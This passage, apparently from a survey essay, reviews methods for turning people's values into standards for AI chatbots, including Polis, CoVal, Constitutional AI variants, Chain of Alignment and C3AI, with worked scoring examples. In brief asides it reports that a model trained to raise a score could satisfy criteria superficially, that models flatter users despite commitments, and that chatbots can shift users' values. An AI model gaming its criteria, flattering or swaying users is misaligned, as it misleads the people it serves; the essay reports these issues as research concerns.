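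A chatbot used to record people's values may also influence them. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) describes an experiment in which 200 adults gave advice on dilemmas. Some first discussed the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, while others read a fixed AI-written response. The conversations temporarily shifted people's priorities towards more personal concerns. A chatbot interviewer that keeps asking for personal stories could plausibly have a similar effect, although the conversations in the experiment were not interviews about values.

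GPT-4 also chooses which values to connect in the stories about wisdom and writes each story to make the change seem plausible, so participants may vote for an arrow partly because its story is good. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know how far a convincing story can sway people. Writing every story in both directions and showing each version to different participants would help measure this.

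### Did experience rise to the top?

In the trial, "expert" values reportedly often ranked highest, even though nobody had decided in advance who the experts were. If this is right, a developer who wants experienced practitioners to shape a model could ask everyone and rely on the participants to recognise who knows best.

The evidence comes only from the abortion question. Klingefjord and colleagues counted participants as experts if they mentioned having or considering an abortion. A language model found 60 such interviews, which produced 20 different values. The most common was "Informed Autonomy", which came up in 22% (about 13) of the interviews. As the researchers added more participants' judgements, this value rose in the PageRank ranking but slipped slightly in a ranking by direct votes.

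So the claim rests on one value in one scenario and one of two ways of counting. The researchers do not report where the other 19 values ended up, or how often people without the experience also chose Informed Autonomy. If it was popular with everyone, its rise is weak evidence about expertise. The woman who produced the "Religious Adherence" card had once thought she was pregnant and had intended to have an abortion, so relevant experience does not lead everyone to the same value.

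PageRank doesn't use information about who has experience. It gives high scores to values at the end of a chain of approved stories, which identifies expertise only if the voters can recognise it. Chi, Ganesan and colleagues found that lay raters often missed cases where clinically trained annotators had noticed a model siding with a user. People voting on a therapist's values could have the same difficulty. Having considered an abortion is also quite different from having spent years advising people who are considering one. A better test would be to run the process on a professional question with both practitioners and lay people, and see whose values rank highest. The researchers would have to know who the practitioners were without the other voters knowing.

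### From the moral graph to a trained model

In 2023 the Meaning Alignment Institute, which ran the trial, planned to build a graph with participants from around the world and 100 cases instead of three. It then wanted to train a model on the graph and find out whether people preferred that model. In *Wise AI*, a grant proposal for the next step, Klingefjord promised a model trained on synthetic data, an evaluation by crowd workers and an academic paper.

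In 2024, the Meaning Alignment Institute released *WiseLLama-8B*, a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, trained on example conversations and on preferences between responses. The values in those conversations came from a language model rather than from the 500 Americans. For each question, the language model worked out what deserved attention in the user's situation, then wrote a response with that in mind. WiseLLama marks which passages of its answers draw on which consideration, so a reader can inspect the stated reasons. The institute says that no paper accompanies the model, and its description gives no evaluation results. WiseLLama therefore shows that a developer can train a model on the format of a values card, but not that training on values elicited from people makes a model behave as those people wanted.

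Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues have since broadened their aims. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) proposes that companies and public institutions, as well as AI systems, work from structured descriptions of what people value. They argue that a constitution in ordinary prose mixes values with slogans and gives a model little help in applying the values to new cases. They describe their alternative as still mostly theoretical, with few implementations.

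### Focus groups and restorative justice

In *STELA*, Bergman, Marchal and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind took a more traditional approach, holding eight online focus groups with 44 Americans from communities that developers seldom consult: women, Latino people, African Americans and Southeast Asians. For each community, four specialists in online abuse listed typical forms of harmful speech. The researchers then had a language model generate conversations on these themes and picked ones that were neither harmless nor plainly offensive. Participants rated the chatbot's responses for appropriateness, discussed them for 90 minutes with a moderator, and rated them again.

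In one conversation, a software engineer from a rural part of Southeast Asia asks about a scholarship for a PhD. The chatbot first says that the user would probably qualify, then takes this back, saying that someone with five years in industry is "no longer considered underprivileged". Participants objected that the chatbot was jumping to conclusions and might put someone off applying. Comments like these contributed to rules against making assumptions about users and sounding too certain. The encyclopedia's editors wrote their own rules, but here two of the researchers, not the participants, derived 38 rules from their notes and the transcripts. Outside specialists checked that these were faithful to what participants had said.

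Bergman and colleagues compared the community rules with the rules that developers had written for Claude, Sparrow and Llama 2. They coded about 21% of the community rules as calls for impartiality, compared with 4% of Sparrow's rules and none of Claude's or Llama 2's. Rules against causing harm made up 11% of the community set but between 30% and 73% of the developers' sets. The method may explain part of this gap. All the conversations concerned the treatment of minorities, which raises questions of bias, and a group that never saw a conversation about weapons had little reason to propose a rule about them. The researchers did ask the first group from each community what was missing, and used the replies to choose examples for the second. They did not train a model on the rules.

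*Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (2025) builds on this approach for healthcare chatbots. Community members and subject experts worked together to develop the categories for judging responses.

Practitioners of restorative justice bring together people who have caused harm and people who have suffered it, to repair the damage instead of punishing anyone. In *AI for Abolition?*, Wang, Epps and colleagues (2025) interviewed nine such practitioners with nearly 100 years of combined experience. Six then joined a group session, where they checked the researchers' findings and imagined how technology might help them mediate an invented conflict.

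The researchers arrived at six principles and turned them into twelve questions for grading a model's output. For example, the principle that violence creates more violence led to a question about whether a response avoids words such as "punishment", "shame" and "should". The principle that people can't spread what they don't practise led to four questions, including whether a response encourages practitioners to reflect on their own biases.

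| Project | Participants | Main material | Who worded the result | Use of the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enni and colleagues | 5 senior editors | Real and deliberately unsuitable answers | Editors and researchers together | Prompt and answer format |
| Klingefjord and colleagues | 500 US adults | Past choices and invented stories | GPT-4, with participants' corrections | Proposed training target |
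| Bergman and colleagues | 44 members of four communities | Borderline chatbot conversations | Researchers | Comparison with developers' rules |
| Wang and colleagues | 9 restorative-justice practitioners | Their own work and an invented conflict | Researchers | Planned grading of models |

The restorative-justice principles are fairly abstract, as one would expect from interviews that discuss the work in general terms, and some sound like things a practitioner might have said without being interviewed. The practitioners checked the findings from their interviews, but Wang and colleagues do not describe showing them model responses. The practitioners may therefore never have had to decide whether "you should apologise" is always a form of violence or sometimes just good advice. The planned tests could help settle such questions, because experts would rate pairs of responses and highlight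 the words behind each rating. When the paper appeared, the researchers were still collecting material for the prompts.

One advantage of starting with the work rather than a chatbot's answers was that the practitioners could say whether and where they wanted a model. They asked for help with agendas, records, statistics for funders, and reflecting on a session afterwards. None of the uses they settled on has a model talking directly to the people in a conflict. An editor or focus-group member who starts with a chatbot's answer can say how to improve it, but may never get the chance to say that a person should have answered instead.

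## How do many statements become one standard?

The encyclopedia's editors turned their value statements into twelve rules by talking through the conflicts between them. This is possible for a handful of people in a workshop but not for a thousand people writing online, so larger projects mostly use a formula to decide what goes into the standard. The moral graph ranks values by which ones people consider wiser. Most other methods count support, but they differ a good deal in how they treat statements that some people want and others reject.

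### Agreement across opinion groups

Polis is an online platform where people submit short statements about an issue and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on each other's. According to *Polis* (Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues, 2021), local and national bodies have used the platform in decisions that affected legislation. The software maps participants by their votes and treats people who land close together as an opinion group.

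For each statement, Polis estimates the share of each group that agrees and multiplies these shares. The aim, according to The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus*, is to prevent a "tyranny of the majority". In a conversation with two groups, the product can reverse the order that a plain average would give:

| Statement | Group 1 agrees | Group 2 agrees | Average | Product |
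|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 50% | 72.5% | 0.475 |
| B | 70% | 70% | 70% | 0.49 |

Statement B wins, although A has the higher average. The group sizes do not affect the result. If group 1 has 900 members and group 2 has 100, B still wins with 700 supporters to A's 905.

The share of voters who agree is unreliable when few people have voted, so Polis adds 1 to the number of agreements and 2 to the number of votes before dividing. A group in which all three voters agree gets 4/5, or 0.80, while one in which all 300 agree gets 301/302, or nearly 1.

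A small group united against a statement can keep the statement's score low even if everyone else supports it. This protects minorities from statements they reject, but it doesn't help statements that only a minority wants. The protection depends heavily on how the software draws the groups. It groups people by their votes, so ten nurses among a thousand participants won't count as a group unless their votes set them apart. Otherwise, the software will put them with whoever votes most like them, and their objections will barely change the share of that group that supports a statement.

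Some researchers use the lowest group's agreement instead of the product. The two rules often rank statements in the same order, but a statement with 95% agreement in one group and 60% in the other has a higher product than one with 70% in both (0.57 to 0.49) and a lower minimum (60% to 70%). I find the minimum easier to defend for a standard that everyone has to live with, because extra enthusiasm in one group cannot make up for reluctance in another.

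Either rule still needs a cut-off. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) set theirs at a product of 0.723, or about 85% agreement in each of two groups, because this gave their public constitution as many ideas as Anthropic's own.

*A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (Dong, Thorburn and colleagues, 2026) found that more ambiguous statements did not win more support across groups in any of four Polis conversations, one about ride-hailing in Taiwan and three about climate policy in Austria. It counted a statement as ambiguous if raters disagreed about what it would permit or prohibit in particular cases. The result is mildly encouraging for anyone who wants a standard to be both specific and widely supported, because rules that reward support across groups might have favoured vague statements, which each side can read in its own way. However,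 a language model simulated the raters, and in a separate test on university speech policies the simulated scores matched human ones only moderately (a rank correlation of 0.48).

A clearer weakness of consensus rules is that they can leave some people with no statement they approve of. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (Hafid, Berriche and Cointet, 2026) compares ways of choosing a few statements from American discussions about protest. One family of methods aims at "justified representation". If 300 people are choosing five statements, then in any group of at least 60 who all approve of the same statement, at least one person must approve of something on the final list. On divisive questions, and with only a few statements to choose, these methods left fewer people with nothing they approved of than a consensus rule did. Picking the most popular statements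 did no better than picking at random.

Proportional lists suit a report to officials, who can read conflicting views and decide between them. But a model has to answer the user, and a standard that includes one group's request for a warm tone and another's for a detached tone represents both groups without specifying how the model should write.

### CoVal: criteria from a crowd

With Polis, people vote on general statements. For *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI asked people what they wanted from the answer to a particular question. About 1,000 participants from 19 countries each saw up to 20 invented user prompts on subjects where values matter, such as whether a universal basic income would help the US economy. For each prompt, they ranked four responses, then rated six ready-made criteria from −10 (a response should avoid this) to +10 (it should do this). They could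 also write and rate their own criteria.

The researchers used language models to remove criteria that were unclear, irrelevant or self-contradictory, such as a request to "be neutral and take a position on one side". This left 986 prompts and about 15,000 criteria, around 15 per prompt. The full dataset keeps all of these criteria, including ones that contradict each other. For the pruned version, a language model and human reviewers rewrote each criterion as something to aim for, merged duplicates and kept up to four highly rated, compatible criteria per prompt.

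To score a response with the full version, the researchers add up the contributions of all the criteria it meets and divide by the best total a response could achieve:

contribution = mean rating × (number of raters)^(1/4)

Suppose the basic-income question has three criteria, with invented ratings:

- Sixteen people rate "cites evidence from real trials" at +6 on average. The fourth root of 16 is 2, so the criterion contributes 12.
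- The same people rate "takes a one-sided stance" at −4 on average, so it contributes −8.
- One participant writes "explains where the idea came from" and rates it +9. With a single rater, it contributes 9.

The best possible total is 12 + 9 = 21. A response that cites evidence but takes a side scores (12 − 8) / 21 = 0.19. One that cites evidence and stays balanced, but leaves out the history, scores 12 / 21 = 0.57.

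The fourth root gives little weight to how many people hold a view. In this example, one person's wish for some history counts for more than sixteen people's dislike of one-sidedness. This can easily happen in the real data, because participants never saw the criteria that others had written, so each criterion a participant wrote has only its author's rating. This could be an advantage for an experienced practitioner, since a point that only one person thought of can still affect the score. But the formula gives the same weight to one person's whim. The pruned version avoids the problem by scoring a response by the share of criteria it meets.

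### Do the scores predict what people prefer?

Hitzig and colleagues tested the scores on 140 of the prompts with 982 participants. Of these, 685 had taken part in the original study and 297 were new, from 31 countries. Each participant ranked three responses to a prompt: the original favourite, a version that a language model had rewritten to meet more of the criteria, and a version rewritten the same number of times just to be clearer and more helpful.

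When participants preferred one of two responses, they preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The scores matched the crowd's combined ranking better, putting about 75% of pairs in the same order. This gap is expected when people disagree, because no single score can match all their rankings. Larger differences in score predicted preferences more reliably than small ones.

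The 75% may overstate how well the criteria predict people's rankings. On the four responses in the original study, the full version's scores matched the crowd's order for only 61% of pairs, and the pruned version's for 58%. Those responses had a wider spread of scores, which should have made their order easier to predict, and the people ranking them had also written and rated the criteria. Hitzig and colleagues warn that the two studies are hard to compare because the responses differed. A third of the new responses had been rewritten to fit the criteria, so the follow-up is better evidence that people like such responses than that the criteria can rank ordinary ones.

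The researchers used CoVal to grade five models from OpenAI's GPT-5 family but did not report training on it. They present it as a tool for diagnosis and research, and warn that a model trained to raise its score could learn to satisfy the criteria superficially.

### What pruning does to minority views

In one prompt, a manager who thinks women are too emotional to lead asks how to avoid hiring them without being sued. In the full version, participants on average favoured both stating a clear moral objection and keeping a neutral, non-judgemental tone. These are hard to combine, and the pruned version includes neither. Under it, a response should warn about the legal risks, challenge the stereotype, make the business case for women leaders, and avoid encouraging men-only advertising.

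Another prompt is about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. Some participants wanted the answer to include the Islamic context, while others wanted no religious or moral commentary unless the user asked for it. The pruned version leaves out the Islamic context but includes a criterion for mentioning the effects on gender equality, which the user had not asked about either. It has room for only four criteria, so less popular ones are dropped, even though someone who knows rural Senegal well might consider the religious context essential to the economics.

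Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the pruned version often reflects the dominant views among their participants. The two versions ordered about 90% of pairs the same way, so pruning seems to change little overall. But the researchers measured accuracy against the participants as a whole, and a rubric can predict the majority's choices well while leaving out everything a small group cares about. Comparing the two versions separately for each group of participants would show whose choices the pruned version predicts less well.

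### Working back from choices to principles

Developers have large collections of human choices between responses, and some researchers try to recover the principles behind them. In *Inverse Constitutional AI*, Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024) show pairs of responses to a language model, tell it which one people preferred, and ask it for principles that would explain the choice. They group similar principles and keep one from each group. The model then applies each remaining principle to the whole dataset, and the researchers rank the principles by the number of choices each predicts correctly minus the number it gets wrong.

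Deriving principles from people's choices can work with little data. In one test, Findeis and colleagues reversed all the human choices, so that the worse response counted as the better one, and derived principles from 65 pairs. On new pairs, GPT-4o matched the reversed choices 27% of the time without the principles and 66% with them. But they call the principles a "lossy" compression of the data and note that different sets of principles can explain the same choices equally well.

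In an example from *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026), an annotator preferred the longer of two replies to a nonsense message. A language model might infer that people like detail, but the annotator had found the other reply a little snarky and dismissive.

Their method, Grounded Constitutional AI, therefore uses people's written reasons as well as their choices. It produces two kinds of principles:

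- **Contextual principles** come from the reasons annotators gave for preferring one response to another. A language model rewrites each reason as a general principle, groups similar ones and summarises each group. The researchers score each result by the number of choices it predicts correctly, divided by the number it applies to plus 9.
- **General principles** come from statements about how AI should behave, which 1,500 people wrote for a dataset called PRISM. These people had no response in front of them to judge, so no choices are available to test the principles on. The method instead favours groups of statements that are close together in meaning, which it takes as a rough sign of consensus.

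The general principles cover things that don't often come up when people compare ordinary responses. If a model already avoids dangerous advice, annotators will rarely have a reason to mention it.

The extra 9 in the contextual score penalizes principles that rarely apply. A principle that applies to 20 choices and gets all of them right scores 20/29, or 0.69, about the same as one that applies to 1,000 and gets 70% right. The inverse method is stricter, and by default discards any principle that applies to less than 10% of the data. Much of what practitioners know is about rare cases, such as the few patients whose headache is an emergency, and both methods could easily lose this knowledge.

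Similar wording can also hide disagreement. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) read the same 1,500 PRISM statements and found that 49% asked for truthfulness. Some of these people wanted sourced claims or expert consensus, some wanted to hear all sides, and a few wanted unpopular views that they thought others were suppressing. Grounded Constitutional AI covers these requests with a principle that the model should offer "factual and accurate information", which all of these people could accept even though it doesn't resolve any of their differences.

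### How people judged the result

Bell and colleagues used each method to produce ten principles and showed the two lists to 51 people. Forty-one personally preferred the grounded list and ten preferred the inverse one. The split was almost the same (40 to 10, with one tie) when they chose a list to govern AI for the US population. They also favored the grounded list on moral grounding, 43 to 2, with six ties.

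I doubt this shows the value of asking for reasons. The inverse list was almost entirely about style, such as using clear structure and giving detailed answers, because it came only from comparisons of ordinary responses. The grounded list also drew on PRISM, which supplied principles about harm and bias. All 70 comments that mentioned safety, ethics or fairness came with a preference for the grounded list. People may have preferred that list because it included ethics, and they might have liked the inverse list just as much if it had included the PRISM principles. Comparing only the contextual half of the grounded list with the inverse list would be a fairer test of whether asking for reasons helps.

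Another 50 people rated the principles one at a time and showed no clear preference for either method. The inverse method's principles scored slightly higher on fairness (4.33 versus 4.08 out of 5). Bell and colleagues conclude that people judge a constitution as a whole, which is a good reason to show practitioners the complete standard before asking them to approve it.

The researchers used these standards to train two copies of Mistral-7B, a small open model, one on each list, and gave both 100 prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. They judged that 11% of the grounded model's responses contained harmful or violent suggestions, compared with 37% for the other. The models did about equally well on tests of general knowledge and social bias. The training prompts came from the same collection as the test prompts, so the result is weak evidence of how the models would behave elsewhere.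 Bell and colleagues describe their principles as candidates that the people affected should still discuss and ratify.

Even a ratified list doesn't settle what to do when its principles conflict. In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) applied lists produced by the inverse method in two ways. In one, a judge read the whole list and picked a response. In the other, each principle counted as one vote and the majority won. The two procedures chose the same response only 73% of the time, or 78% with better-written principles. Wording therefore explains part of the disagreement, but much of the decision still depends on how somebody applies the list.

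### Public aims, expert rules

A member of the public choosing between two replies to someone in a mental health crisis may want the person to survive but misjudge which reply would help. Her choice then combines a value with a mistaken prediction. Konya, Ovadya and colleagues (2024) tried to separate values from predictions in *Chain of Alignment* by asking the public what a chatbot should achieve and experts how to achieve it.

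About 300 Americans first proposed good outcomes, bad outcomes and values for three kinds of mental health conversation, from general information to emergencies. GPT-4 combined the statements that had support across demographic groups into objectives, and about seven mental health experts revised the wording. Another 300 or so Americans then voted on the objectives. An objective stayed in if it had more than 75% support overall and more than 66% in every demographic group. The final sets had 96% to 98% support.

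Seven experts then worked out rules for reaching these objectives. One objective was to avoid leaving the user with clinically inaccurate beliefs, and a matching rule barred the chatbot from promising that a recommendation "will" improve a symptom. The experts judged whether each rule would help, hurt or make no difference to each objective. A rule's weight is the share of experts who said "help" minus the share who said "hurt", averaged over the objectives.

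A judge, GPT-4o, scored how well a response followed each rule, from −1 (breaks it) to 1 (follows it). The reward is the weighted average of these scores:

reward = Σ (weight × score) / Σ weight

If a response follows a rule with weight 0.6 and breaks one with weight 0.2, its reward is (0.6 − 0.2) / 0.8 = 0.5.

On 65 responses, the reward had a correlation of 0.84 with experts' ratings of how well the responses served the objectives. Weighting all the rules equally gave almost the same correlation (0.83). These results are from 2024 and used a judge that developers have long since surpassed. Konya and colleagues used the reward only to grade responses. They proposed training a model with it but did not do so.

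Before judging the rules against the objectives, the experts said whether they personally supported each rule. Their support correlated slightly negatively with how well a rule tracked the quality of responses (an average of −0.17), while their judgements of whether it served the objectives correlated slightly positively (0.23). With so few responses, this could be due to chance. Still, it is probably better to ask clinicians "Would this rule help the user understand their diagnosis?" than "Do you support this rule?"

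The near-unanimous support for the objectives is less impressive than it looks, because few people would vote against users understanding their condition better. Most of the disagreement is therefore about the rules, which the public did not vote on. Leaving the public out of that decision makes sense if experts disagree only about what works. But the three psychiatrists in Jafari and colleagues' study differed partly over what good care is, and the public may have as much right to an opinion on that as they do.

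### When practitioners disagree for good reasons

Suppose 20 clinicians consider whether a chatbot should remind distressed users that it is an AI. Twelve want the reminder, because the chatbot cannot tell how isolated a user is. Eight oppose it, because a cold reply may make the person close the chat. Say the twelve would rate the reminder +8 and the eight −7, and that each side votes and chooses between responses accordingly. The methods treat this one disagreement quite differently:

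| Method | Arithmetic | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Polis, if the two sides form the groups | 13/14 × 1/10 = 0.09 | Leaves the reminder out |
| CoVal, full version | Mean rating of +2 | Keeps it with a low weight |
| CoVal, pruned version | Mean rating of +2 | Drops it if four compatible criteria rate higher |
| Grounded Constitutional AI | Predicts 60% of choices; the opposite rule predicts 40% | May adopt the majority's rule |
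| Chain of Alignment | 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 | Keeps it with a low weight |

CoVal's mean would also be +2 if all 20 clinicians mildly liked the reminder, and Chain of Alignment's weight would also be 0.2 if four thought it helped and sixteen thought it made no difference, so neither number shows that the clinicians are deeply divided. To see the split, a reader would have to check CoVal's published ratings or Chain of Alignment's separate tallies of "help" and "hurt".

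Leaving the reminder out of the standard, as Polis would, is also not neutral, because the model's earlier training then determines whether its responses include one.

The clinicians' reasons suggest a better answer than any of these. The clinicians might agree that the chatbot should first respond to the person's distress and mention later that it is an AI. Polis and CoVal are unlikely to arrive at this rule unless a participant proposes it. Grounded Constitutional AI has a language model write new principles, but tells it to leave out contextual details, which this rule needs. Chain of Alignment lets experts write such a rule when they revise the list, before anyone calculates a weight.

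The encyclopedia's editors had a similar step in their workshop. If the clinicians still disagree after this kind of discussion, they can mark the point as contested in the standard.

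## How should a standard be worded?

Once editors or clinicians have agreed on what they want, somebody has to write it down in a form that works for training. The people behind the standard must recognise it as theirs and a judge must be able to apply it to new answers, but wording that suits one purpose often doesn't suit the other.

### One value in five forms

The encyclopedia's editors could put their value "Do not talk down to the reader" into a standard in at least five ways:

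| Form | Possible wording |
|---|---|
| General principle | Treat readers as capable people, whatever they already know about the subject. |
| Comparison | Choose the response that is less condescending to the reader. |
| Concrete rule | Do not comment on how easy or obvious something is. |
| Yes-or-no criterion | Is the answer free of phrases such as "of course", "simply put" and "as everyone knows"? |
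| Annotated example | *Avoid:* "Don't worry, the Kalmar Union is simpler than it sounds!" *Better:* "The Kalmar Union, formed in 1397, joined Denmark, Norway and Sweden under one monarch." *Reason:* The first version presumes that the reader is nervous and puts off the explanation. |

The general principle is probably closest to what the editors meant. It also covers kinds of condescension that nobody thought to list, such as comparing three kingdoms to three friends sharing a flat. But judges have to decide for themselves what treating someone as capable involves, and they may disagree.

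The comparison will be easier to make, because the judge doesn't have to decide how much condescension is too much. Comparisons also suit training methods that learn from pairs of answers. However, one answer always wins, even when an editor would reject both.

Editors can check the concrete rule quickly and point to the sentence that broke it. But an answer can obey the rule and still be patronising, and the rule would also forbid a harmless remark that mathematicians consider a proof trivial.

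Judges should agree most often on the yes-or-no criterion, since they only have to look for certain phrases. But it is also the furthest from the editors' value. A model can pass by replacing "of course" with "naturally", and an editor who saw only the criterion might not guess its purpose.

An annotated example conveys tone best, and the reason given with it shows which feature matters. But editors need time to write enough examples, and a model may still copy features that the reason doesn't mention, such as putting a date near the start.

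### How C3AI reworded 185 principles

The most detailed study of wording is *C3AI*, in which Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues (2025) gathered 495 statements about good behaviour. Their sources included Anthropic's early principles, ideas that members of the public submitted to Collective Constitutional AI, and a questionnaire that psychologists use to measure values. They kept 185, and a language model rewrote each one to begin "The assistant should", and then again to begin "Choose the response that".

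These steps can change the meaning. The questionnaire item "It is important to him not to be humiliated" describes what a man wants for himself, but it became an instruction for an assistant to choose the response that never humiliates the user. Under another principle, the better response is the one that puts the user in charge of other people, which few would want from a chatbot. The researchers checked the rewritten principles themselves and left 88.5% unchanged.

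They then took 1,800 conversations, each with two possible responses and a record of which one people had preferred. For every conversation and every principle, a small language model, Llama-3-8B, chose the response that fitted the principle better. Its choices matched people's preferences 57.8% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. The rate for individual principles ranged from 51% to 63%.

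Two of the researchers labelled each principle as positive (what a response should contain) or negative (what it should avoid), and as describing either a behaviour or a lasting trait. Positive principles had 27% higher odds of matching people's preferences than negative ones. If a negative principle matched 55% of the time, a positive one would match only about 61% of the time. Principles about traits had 5% lower odds than principles about behaviour, a difference of about one percentage point.

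Next, the researchers trained two models on 11,230 conversations from a dataset about harmful requests. One model used all 58 of Anthropic's early principles. The other used 15, which the researchers picked with a statistical method that groups principles leading to similar choices and drops redundant ones. The short list worked about as well as the long one. On a test of resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards), the model with 15 principles scored 0.68, compared with 0.58 for the model with 58 and 0.45 for the starting model. On a test of misuse, the two trained models scored 0.69 and 0.70.

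In a test of which principles the models had learned to follow, Llama-3-8B compared their answers to 300 new questions with the starting model's answers, one principle at a time. This time the negative principles did better than the positive ones. Eight of the ten principles on which the 58-principle model did best were negative, and eight of the ten on which it did worst were positive.

### Why the two results differ

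Kyrychenko and colleagues suggest that models follow rules rigidly, and so handle specific prohibitions better than abstract ideals. This may partly explain their results, but several other explanations are possible.

The first test measured which principles pick out answers that people like, and the second measured how training changed a model. People may like friendly answers even if training on harmful requests makes a model less friendly. On the principle favoring friendly responses, the 58-principle model beat the starting model in only 26% of comparisons. Across all 58 principles it won 45.5%, so by this measure training made it slightly worse at following its own constitution.

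The positive and negative principles also differed in topic, because the researchers did not write each principle both ways. Many of the negative ones were about caution, such as not offering medical advice or not offending people from other cultures, and training on harmful requests is likely to make a model more cautious however the principles are worded.

The judge was also unreliable. Two of the 58 principles list the same qualities in different orders, "most harmless, helpful, and honest" and "the most helpful, honest, and harmless". The trained model won 58% of comparisons on the first and 34% on the second. The judge compared the same answers both times, so this gap almost certainly comes from its sensitivity to word order. The gap is about as large as the differences between principles that the researchers wanted to explain.

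The editors' value does not fit the pattern either. The principle with the lowest win rate (23%) requires ethical awareness "without sounding excessively condescending", and the researchers had labelled it negative. A model that has learned to refuse harmful requests may well have become preachier.

Finally, the judge was Llama-3-8B, and the trained models were built on it. Llama-3-8B dates from 2024 and was small even then, so the finding that models follow prohibitions better is a poor guide to wording a standard now. The preference for positive wording is supported by more data, but the effect is small and depends on the same judge.

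The editors have a simpler reason to use both kinds of wording. A model can avoid talking down to readers by explaining nothing, so the prohibition needs a positive counterpart, such as their rule that answers should define essential concepts.

### General principles and professional detail

In *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (2023), Kundu, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic asked whether a constitution needs a list of principles. They wrote four principles against each of five worrying traits, such as a stated desire for power. They trained one scoring model on choices an AI made between answers using these principles, and another on choices guided only by the idea of doing what is best for humanity.

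The general version was nearly as good at detecting the five traits. Crowdworkers also judged a chatbot trained with it to be almost as harmless as one trained on principles about specific harms. The general version worked best with the largest models, which had 175 billion parameters. Detailed principles still gave finer control over particular harms.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) points out that a model given a general principle will fill in the principle's meaning from its training data, and may favour views that are common there. If the encyclopedia's standard were only "Write what is best for readers", the model might well adopt the friendly, chatty style that is common online and that the editors rejected.

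A later study, *Domain-Specific Constitutional AI* (Lyu, Song and colleagues, 2025), compared general and specific principles for mental health. The researchers trained one copy of a model with 1 billion parameters on four general principles and another on four specific ones. For example, the general principle "Ensure access to critical resources" became "Include relevant crisis resources (988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline)". Trained evaluators scored each model's answers to 100 questions on five guidelines, for up to 50 points in total. The original model averaged 13.7, the one with general principles 18.3 and the one with specific principles 24.1. A model three times the size, without this training, scored 19.9.

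When the researchers replaced the two specific principles on crisis resources and professional help with general ones, the score fell to 19.5, so those two principles account for about four-fifths of the advantage. One of the five guidelines is about providing resources in a crisis, so part of the gain comes from principles that named what the evaluators were looking for. That can't be the whole explanation, because scores rose on all five guidelines. The best model still averaged only 2.7 out of 10 for handling critical situations. The researchers trained only one model per set of principles, so some of the difference could be due to chance.

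Another problem with the specific principle about 988 is that the number is for people in North America, so a model that follows the principle literally will give the wrong number to someone in Denmark.

Lyu and colleagues took their principles from published guidance, which most large models have probably already learned. A harder test would be a standard that departs from common advice. Williams, Zannone and Mateen (2026), in *Alignment Plausibility*, give two examples from clinical practice: a model should not offer reassurance that helps someone keep avoiding what they fear, and it should gently challenge a distorted belief instead of going along with it. They argue that today's constitutions are too general to produce such behaviour, and note that models still flatter users despite written commitments against it. But the flattery could equally be a failure of training, since a commitment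 not to flatter people is already fairly specific.

Joe Carlsmith, who helped write Claude's current constitution, argued for general guidance in a talk at Yale Law School in March 2026. He thinks models given strict rules will often follow them and do worse as a result, because the rules capture less than the models already understand about human life. He recommends explaining the reasons behind a request and using examples to settle the borderline cases that matter. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) argues that good judgement can adapt when circumstances change, so general guidance may also last longer. Carlsmith accepts that relying on a model's judgement makes its behaviour harder to predict.

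His argument is strongest where the model interprets words as the editors do. A model has surely learned what "condescending" usually means, but it has no basis for inferring that these editors want answers never to say "you". The editors therefore need specific rules mainly where their standards differ from ordinary good writing, and can leave the rest to general principles.

A standard can also include both levels. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) used Claude Opus 4.7 to turn Claude's constitution into 329 items for scoring responses. Each item has a definition, a scale, guidance for the judge and the passage it came from. If every criterion were similarly linked to a value, the editors could see why a list of banned phrases exists and drop it if it stopped serving its purpose.

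### Rules that judges read differently

In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) rewrote 56 of Anthropic's early principles as rules beginning "Your response must". Five open models then judged whether responses in real chatbot conversations complied. On 20 of the rules, at least one judge disagreed with the others in more than half of cases.

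The rule against unsupported assumptions about the user, which is also in the editors' standard, was one of the five most disputed. In C3AI, it was one of the principles on which the trained models did best. The two studies used different judges, but they also used different tasks. Seeing which of two answers assumes less about the user is probably easier than deciding how much an answer can assume before it breaks the rule.

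He and colleagues also tried to make rules clearer. They had one judge apply each rule in 12 ways borrowed from legal interpretation, such as reading it narrowly or broadly. If a share *p* of these readings finds that a response complies, the disagreement is

*D* = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

*D* is 0 when all the readings agree, 1 when they split evenly, and about 0.41 when they split 11 to 1. Another model then reworded five of the most disputed rules to reduce *D*. Three of the five became prohibitions, including the first two here:

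| Original rule: the response must... | *D* | Revised rule: the response must... | *D* |
|---|---|---|---|
| discourage and oppose torture, slavery and cruelty | 0.27 | not promote or condone them | 0.03 |
| respect everyone's privacy, independence and reputation | 0.35 | not infringe upon them | 0.10 |
| minimize overall threats to humanity | 0.41 | prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm | 0.03 |

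The prohibitions are clearer because a response can obey them by not mentioning the subject. For example, it is debatable whether a soup recipe breaks the original rule to oppose torture, but it clearly obeys a rule not to promote torture.

The revised rule is also weaker, because a model could now follow it without objecting when someone praises torture. Most of the seven people who checked the revisions saw no substantial change in meaning, but the researchers warn that a more consistent rule may not be what its authors intended. The editors could get near-perfect agreement by changing "Treat readers as capable people" to "Do not insult the reader", but they would lose most of what they meant.

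### Longer definitions

Another way to reduce disagreement is to keep the rule and add rulings on borderline cases. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (Berlin and Swanda, 2026) does this for three categories of harmful content. Its document on harassment runs to over 300 lines and includes exceptions and worked examples. Berlin and Swanda used these documents to label conversations, not to train a chatbot.

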